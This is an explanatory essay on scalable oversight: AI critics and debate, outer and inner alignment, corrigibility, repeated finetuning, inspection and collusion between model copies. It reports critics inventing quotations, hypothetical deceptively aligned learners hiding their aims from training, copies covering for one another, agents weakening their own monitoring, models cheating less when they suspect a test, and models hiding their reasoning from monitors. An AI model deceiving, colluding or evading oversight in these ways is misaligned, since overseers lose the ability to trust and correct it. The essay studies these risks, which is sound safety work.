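The critic's reward did not depend on whether its criticism was true. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit its judge unless the rules restrict it. When they also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted, the critic invented quotations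 and falsely said that the author had misread the problem.

A penalty for rejected criticisms would make invention less attractive. Suppose the critic earns 1 if the judge upholds a flaw and loses c if the judge rejects it, and the judge upholds invented flaws with probability f. An invented flaw then earns

f − c(1 − f)

on average, which is negative if c is greater than f/(1 − f). For a judge who accepts one invented flaw in five, any penalty above 0.25 is enough. But the same penalty would keep a critic quiet about a real flaw that it had less than a 20% chance of explaining convincingly. And if training makes the critic a better liar, f rises and the penalty has to rise with it.

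Another remedy is to let someone answer the critic. With the weakened judge, letting the author reply brought accuracy almost back to the level debate had reached with the ordinary judge, although the author also learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training in mathematics has already used one model to criticise proofs and another to criticise those criticisms.

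The critic may also have to keep learning. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside the author were no better than having no critic. This could be a problem for recursive reward modelling, where the assistants finish training before the next system starts to search for errors they miss. But the runs covered only mathematics, and a person using several assistants might notice errors that a single fixed critic misses.

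A critic can be useful even if it is much weaker than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model comment on a larger model's answer, and the larger model then revised it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the small model solved 40% alone and the larger one solved 71.7%. With the small model's comments, the larger one solved 75%, or two more problems. On a test of following precise instructions, another pair of models improved from 61.6% to 72.1%.

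Some of that improvement probably came from having a second try. With 16 attempts at each instruction, at least one succeeded 77.8% of the time without revision and 90.8% with ordinary comments. When the researchers instead reused comments that had made a correct answer wrong, where they could find one, the figure was still 88.0%. They did not test revision without any comments, so it is uncertain how much the comments themselves helped.

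Jin and colleagues then trained the larger models to give the same answers without the comments as they would have given with them. At the best point in training, accuracy had risen from 61.6% to 68.7% on instructions and from 38.2% to 42.7% on science questions. By the end of training, the science score had fallen to 39.3%.

The results provide little evidence about a critic's incentives, because training never rewarded the critic. It therefore had no incentive to invent flaws or to look harder for real ones. The researchers also checked each revision against a known answer and kept only the comments that led to a correct one. On a task beyond human scale, developers would have no known answers to check against and would need a judge to decide which comments had helped.

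### Whether weaker judges do better with debate

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. The judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, rose by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and did not clearly change in the other two. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers less often.

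In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and adding it also led the judge to do less of its own work. One judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds. A second independent adviser did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit there did not come simply from more computation.

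Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both people and models on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. These are some of the results, with the models given no artificial prior beliefs:

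| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 after a debate could be chance, but the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, is too large to be chance. The result for people is encouraging, although those who read a debate happened to start below 50%, and guessing alone would have raised them to 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not help further.

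Nobody had trained those debaters to win. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied rhetorical tricks that such training might teach. They had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as extra length, jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had selected debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick may have a smaller effect. But training debaters to win would also select for tricks that sway the judge, and would do so over many more rounds.

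Debate needs a critic that knows more than the judge and a judge who can still check what the critic says. As the debaters get stronger, the critic can tell the judge more, but its misleading arguments also get harder to spot. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games in the analysis that IAIFI summarised, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

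The judge's own ability may matter more than the size of the gap between judge and learner. In Wang's experiments, which had no critic, one judge was about six times the size of its learner, and a more capable judge was about five times the size of its own learner. The more capable judge took about 3.5 times as long to fool. However, the experiments covered only twelve combinations of small models, too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap. Nearly all of the judges were also at least as large as their learners, whereas a person would be judging a much more capable system.

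## What the trained model may come to aim at

Imitation, ratings, approval and debate reinforce different answers, but none of them determines why the trained model gives those answers. A learner that matches the amplified team on every training question may be working out what the team would conclude, or it may have learned something else that leads to the same answers.

Hubinger divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the question of whether people would like what a model did if it really were trying to get the best possible score. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that is in fact trying to do what the objective rewards. A rating that favours copied pictures is a failure of outer alignment, because the objective rewards the copying. Inner alignment can fail even when nothing is wrong with the objective.

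Here, a model's aim is whatever its choices tend to bring about in many different situations. The model need not be conscious of that aim.

### Good answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose a learner trains on questions about transit plans, and every plan in the training data has a summary table with the correct total cost. The amplified team adds up the costs item by item, but the learner reads the total from the table because that is easier. Both methods give the same answer to every training question, so they have the same loss, and training does not push the learner toward the team's method. The answers differ only when a city submits a plan with an outdated table, and the learner then reports the wrong total.

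This learner does not hide its fault, so a person who tries a few plans with wrong tables will find it. Adding such plans to the training data should correct the fault.

Deceptive alignment is much harder to find. A deceptively aligned model has an aim that differs from the training objective, but it behaves well in training so that training doesn't change that aim. Suppose the learner favours building as many tram lines as possible. If it exaggerates passenger numbers in training, the loss rises and the next update weakens the habit. If it forecasts honestly until a city relies on it, it keeps its preference for trams. More training questions don't help much, because the learner answers those well too.

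To behave this way, a model must care about what happens after its current answer, because otherwise it would have nothing to protect. It must also know enough about its training to predict what an update would do, and be able to guess when training is over.

Hubinger calls such a model myopic, while MONA uses the word for the training. Myopic training doesn't reward long-term schemes, but a network could still acquire a long-term aim that leads it to choose single steps that are rated well.

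### Passing good behaviour from round to round

Christiano's hope is that good behaviour passes from each round of amplification to the next. A cooperative learner helps a person to form a cooperative overseer, and that overseer trains the next learner to be cooperative as well. This is an argument by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove something for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that each case implies the next. It needs five premises:

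1. The first learner is cooperative. It is weak enough for a person to supervise alone.
2. A person working with several cooperative copies makes a cooperative overseer. Splitting and combining questions does not create a system that pursues something none of its members chose.
3. The overseer knows enough about the next learner's work to give it a good training signal.
4. A learner that trains on a good signal becomes cooperative, and remains so on questions unlike those it trained on.
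5. Small faults do not build up over the rounds.

Yudkowsky's example of workers who follow rules they don't understand challenges the claim about combining copies. The problem of informed oversight concerns the claim about the overseer's knowledge. Even if both claims hold, training on a good signal can still produce the learner that reads costs from a table, or the one that secretly favours trams. The induction needs inner alignment to succeed in every round.

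Christiano first stated the argument in terms of "benign" agents, which act in line with their users' preferences. But no learner will represent anyone's preferences exactly, so if "benign" means a perfect match, the induction fails at the first step. In a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*, he wrote that he should have been arguing for a different property.

### Corrigibility as a broad target

Christiano calls a system "corrigible" if it helps its users find out whether they built the right system and fix it if they didn't. Such a system keeps them informed about what it is doing, helps them clarify what they want, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. It also helps make sure that later AI systems do all this. This meaning is much broader than the one people often use, which is a system that lets its users switch it off or change it.

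He expects this from a system that follows its overseer's short-term preferences, because those preferences include wanting the off button to work. A system that pursues its users' long-term values and cooperates only as a means to them is more fragile. If it has their values slightly wrong, it may achieve more of what it values by resisting correction, which would make it and its users adversaries.

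Suppose a learner believes that the city cares about construction costs twice as much as it really does. A learner that simply pursues low costs will want the next learner to share this mistaken weighting, while a corrigible one will want the next learner to weigh costs as the city does. The corrigible learner doesn't know the right weighting, but it knows the city would want the mistake corrected, so it helps people look for the mistake. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, in which many imperfect starting points lead to acceptable results. He compares training a series of such systems to walking along the bottom of a ravine, while others compare it to walking on a balance beam.

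His argument can be put in a simple formula, though he doesn't use one. Let dₙ be the size of the flaw after round n. Each round multiplies the old flaw by λ and adds a new one of size ε:

dₙ₊₁ = λdₙ + ε

Suppose that each round adds a new flaw of size 1 (ε = 1), starting from none, and that corrigibility breaks down when the total reaches 5. If each round halves the old flaw (λ = 0.5), the total never reaches 2. If the old flaw carries over unchanged (λ = 1), the breakdown comes in the fifth round. If it grows by half each time (λ = 1.5), the breakdown comes in the fourth. Christiano needs λ to be below 1, and the usual worry about inherited distortions is that it is 1 or more.

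The obvious difficulty is a flaw in the corrigibility itself. A learner can help people find its mistakes about costs, but if it has become slightly less willing to report mistakes, it will be less help in finding that flaw. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, and he thinks the task is to build agents whose likely successors stay inside it.

He also argues that corrigibility is easy to learn, much as he thought a vague idea of people was enough for approval, and that more capable systems will predict their overseers' objections better. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out deceptive alignment. The learner that favours trams also has to predict its overseer's objections to avoid correction. Better prediction makes a deceptive learner like this harder to catch, even though it also makes a cooperative one more helpful.

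Yudkowsky objected that an AI system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it could reinterpret. He conceded that the system could fail to apply learned corrigibility to unfamiliar inputs, as with anything else a network learns. His preferred remedy was adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make the system misbehave and training on them.

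### What repeated training does to a trait

Experiments can partly answer whether flaws shrink or grow over repeated training. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait and followed it through many rounds of training. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The seven traits included flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give harmful advice. Another model scored from 1 to 100 how strongly the replies showed each trait. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score was at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

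In the imitation experiments, each round trained a fresh copy of the original model on text from the previous round's model. Given enough examples, a mystical and effusive tone held steady for at least 20 rounds. With few examples, the outcome could depend on tiny details. A model that began with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious in some runs, but with 26 examples the trait had almost vanished by the sixth round.

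This growth was hard to reproduce. When Roe and colleagues kept the same first model but changed the random choices in later rounds, superstition grew in none of 10 repeats and flattery grew in 5. When they trained on free-form documents instead of replies, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. Growth also tended to ruin the text, and one model ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

The result was different when the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. In the main set-up, each round after the first used the latest model's reply as the preferred one and the original model's as the rejected one, and continued training the network from the previous round. Traits grew in this set-up under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, while the replies mostly stayed coherent. Restarting each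 round from the original network nearly always prevented the growth.

In the formula, λ was usually 1 or less for imitation and could be more than 1 for continual preference training. The imitation result is reassuring about runaway growth, but it gives little support to the idea of a basin. A trait that holds steady for 20 rounds is the persistent distortion that worries Christiano's critics. Where traits faded, imperfect copying seems to have weakened them, and no process had detected and corrected them. Imperfect copying could presumably weaken a good trait such as honesty too.

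These experiments also differ from amplification in several ways. The 2018 algorithm trains a single network continuously by imitation, whereas Roe and colleagues mostly restarted the network when they tested imitation, and their main preference experiments pushed the new model away from the original. No expert split questions or combined answers, so nobody could remove a trait or strengthen it through biased ratings. The datasets were small, the prompts were single requests, and each trait was visible in ordinary replies. A deceptive aim would not be visible there, so a similar test could give it a low score in every round.

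### What inspection has to find

If answers don't reveal the learner's aim, the overseer has to inspect the learner some other way. Hubinger's versions of amplification give this job to the amplified team. The team examines the network's internal workings and searches for inputs that make the network misbehave. He compares imitative amplification, in which the learner copies the team, with approval-based amplification, in which the learner tries to earn the team's approval:

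| | Imitation with periodic inspection | Imitation with training on the inspection | Approval with training on the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner scores well for | Matching the team | Matching the team and looking safe to it | Pleasing the team and looking safe to it |
| When the team inspects it | Whenever the copy that supplies the targets changes | Throughout training | Throughout training |
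| Who is in the ideal limit | People consulting people | People consulting people | People consulting models that seek approval |
| What could go wrong | The learner becomes deceptive between inspections and hides it | The learner learns to pass inspection without being safe | The learner learns to pass inspection and to fool the person who rates it |

Periodic inspection has to be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, because a model that is already deceptive may disguise its internal workings. Training the model on the inspection results, which Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training, could prevent deception from developing by steering the model away from it at every update. But this makes the inspection another score to maximise, and the team may also have to do far more inspecting.

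Hubinger suggests that the team check whether the learner is myopic, which is simpler than looking for deception. A myopic learner chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, and not by the answer's effects. A learner that chose answers by their effects might give the expert simpler and less useful ones, because an expert who relies on simple answers is easier to predict. Single updates in imitation training do not reward this behavior, so a learner that showed it would have an aim that its objective did not give it.

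Hubinger's worries apply more strongly to approval-based amplification than to imitation. HCH consists entirely of people, and developers can choose those people and tell them how to work. In the limit of approval-based amplification, models that seek approval sit at every level of the tree, so a guarantee would have to cover the behaviour of all of them. The objective also directly rewards fooling the person. Hubinger thinks this could make a learner more prone to deception in general, and more likely to hide facts during inspection or obscure its internal workings if the team examines them. A learner that imitates can still turn out deceptive, but its training doesn't give it practice at fooling its inspector.

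On the other hand, a learner trained for approval may give the team more helpful information, which would make the team better at inspection. It may also come up with ideas that no person would have had. Some of those ideas will be persuasive but bad. Developers will notice if they fail as soon as somebody tries them, but if they take years to fail, approval will look like the better method for a long time.

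Developers could combine the two by having the person decide on an answer before seeing the learner's, then base their approval on how close the learner's answer is to their own. The ideal limit is then HCH again. But this gives up most of what approval was supposed to add, since an answer better than the person's own would get less approval for being different.

Inspection is difficult with either method. Under periodic inspection, the team is always at least as capable as the systems the learner copied, but the learner may find a more efficient way to do what those systems do and overtake them. Even a team more capable than the learner can miss a hidden aim if hiding one is easier than finding it.

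### Copies that share an aim

Amplification relies on copies of the model checking one another's work. All the copies run the same network, so if that network has acquired an unwanted aim, every copy has it.

Whether copies of the network would cover for each other depends on whether each copy's aim concerns its own answer or the world. If each copy wants only its own answer to score well, two copies want different things, and neither gains by covering for the other. But if the network wants the tram line built, all its copies share that aim. One can give a low cost estimate, another can give a high passenger forecast, and a third, asked to check the forecast, can approve it. They don't need to communicate, because each can work out what would help the tram line and expect the others to do the same.

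Adding more copies does not solve this. Let s be the chance that the network has such an aim, and suppose that otherwise each copy misses a serious error one time in ten, independently of the rest. If copies with the shared aim always let the error pass, the chance that all n of them miss it is

s + (1 − s) · 0.1ⁿ

With s at 1%, one checker misses the error about 11% of the time and three checkers miss it 1.1% of the time. Adding more checkers cannot bring the figure below 1%. Debate has the same weakness, because two debaters who both want the tram have no reason to expose the argument that favours it.

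Splitting questions finely gives some protection, because a copy that sees only a request for last year's interest rates can't tell which answer would help the tram. But somebody has to see enough of the plan to combine the answers, and a copy that sees the whole plan can tell which answer would help. Developers could also have a separately trained model do some of the checking, which helps to the extent that its aims differ from those of the copies.

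Corrigibility would make bargains between AI systems less reliable. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that if people can always override a system's commitments, another system can't trust those commitments more than it trusts those people. The reader saw this as a drawback, because AI systems might otherwise use binding agreements to cooperate for good purposes. It is an advantage when copies of a system are supposed to check one another. But it doesn't prevent collusion between copies that already share a goal, since they don't need an agreement.

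### How current models treat their overseers

Recent models sometimes treat their overseers in ways their developers did not intend. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had weakened the systems monitoring them during routine coding work, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for this behaviour.

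The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. In one of the tests, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

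The OpenAI cases and the AISI finding are relevant to whether a model can tell when somebody is watching, which deceptive alignment requires. They don't test amplification, since neither involved an expert who split questions among copies of a learner, and they don't show what aims such training would produce.

A model could also suspect a test without behaving better because of it. A small experiment comes closer to showing that suspicion does improve behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice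 did the work in a couple of days, used only one task, and calls the work very tentative.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed or whether the change was for the better. Without that information, the figure is hard to interpret.

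*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that, during reinforcement learning, sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training. A corrigible model might do this to keep a bad habit from spreading, but a deceptively aligned one could use the same reasoning to protect an aim. Either way, the model is thinking about more than its current answer, so it would fail Hubinger's check for myopia.

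Reading a model's written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. 凤凰网 reports that in the AISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. An amplified team that inspected its learner only by setting it questions and reading its reasoning could therefore miss a lot, so its oversight depends heavily on whether it can examine the network directly.
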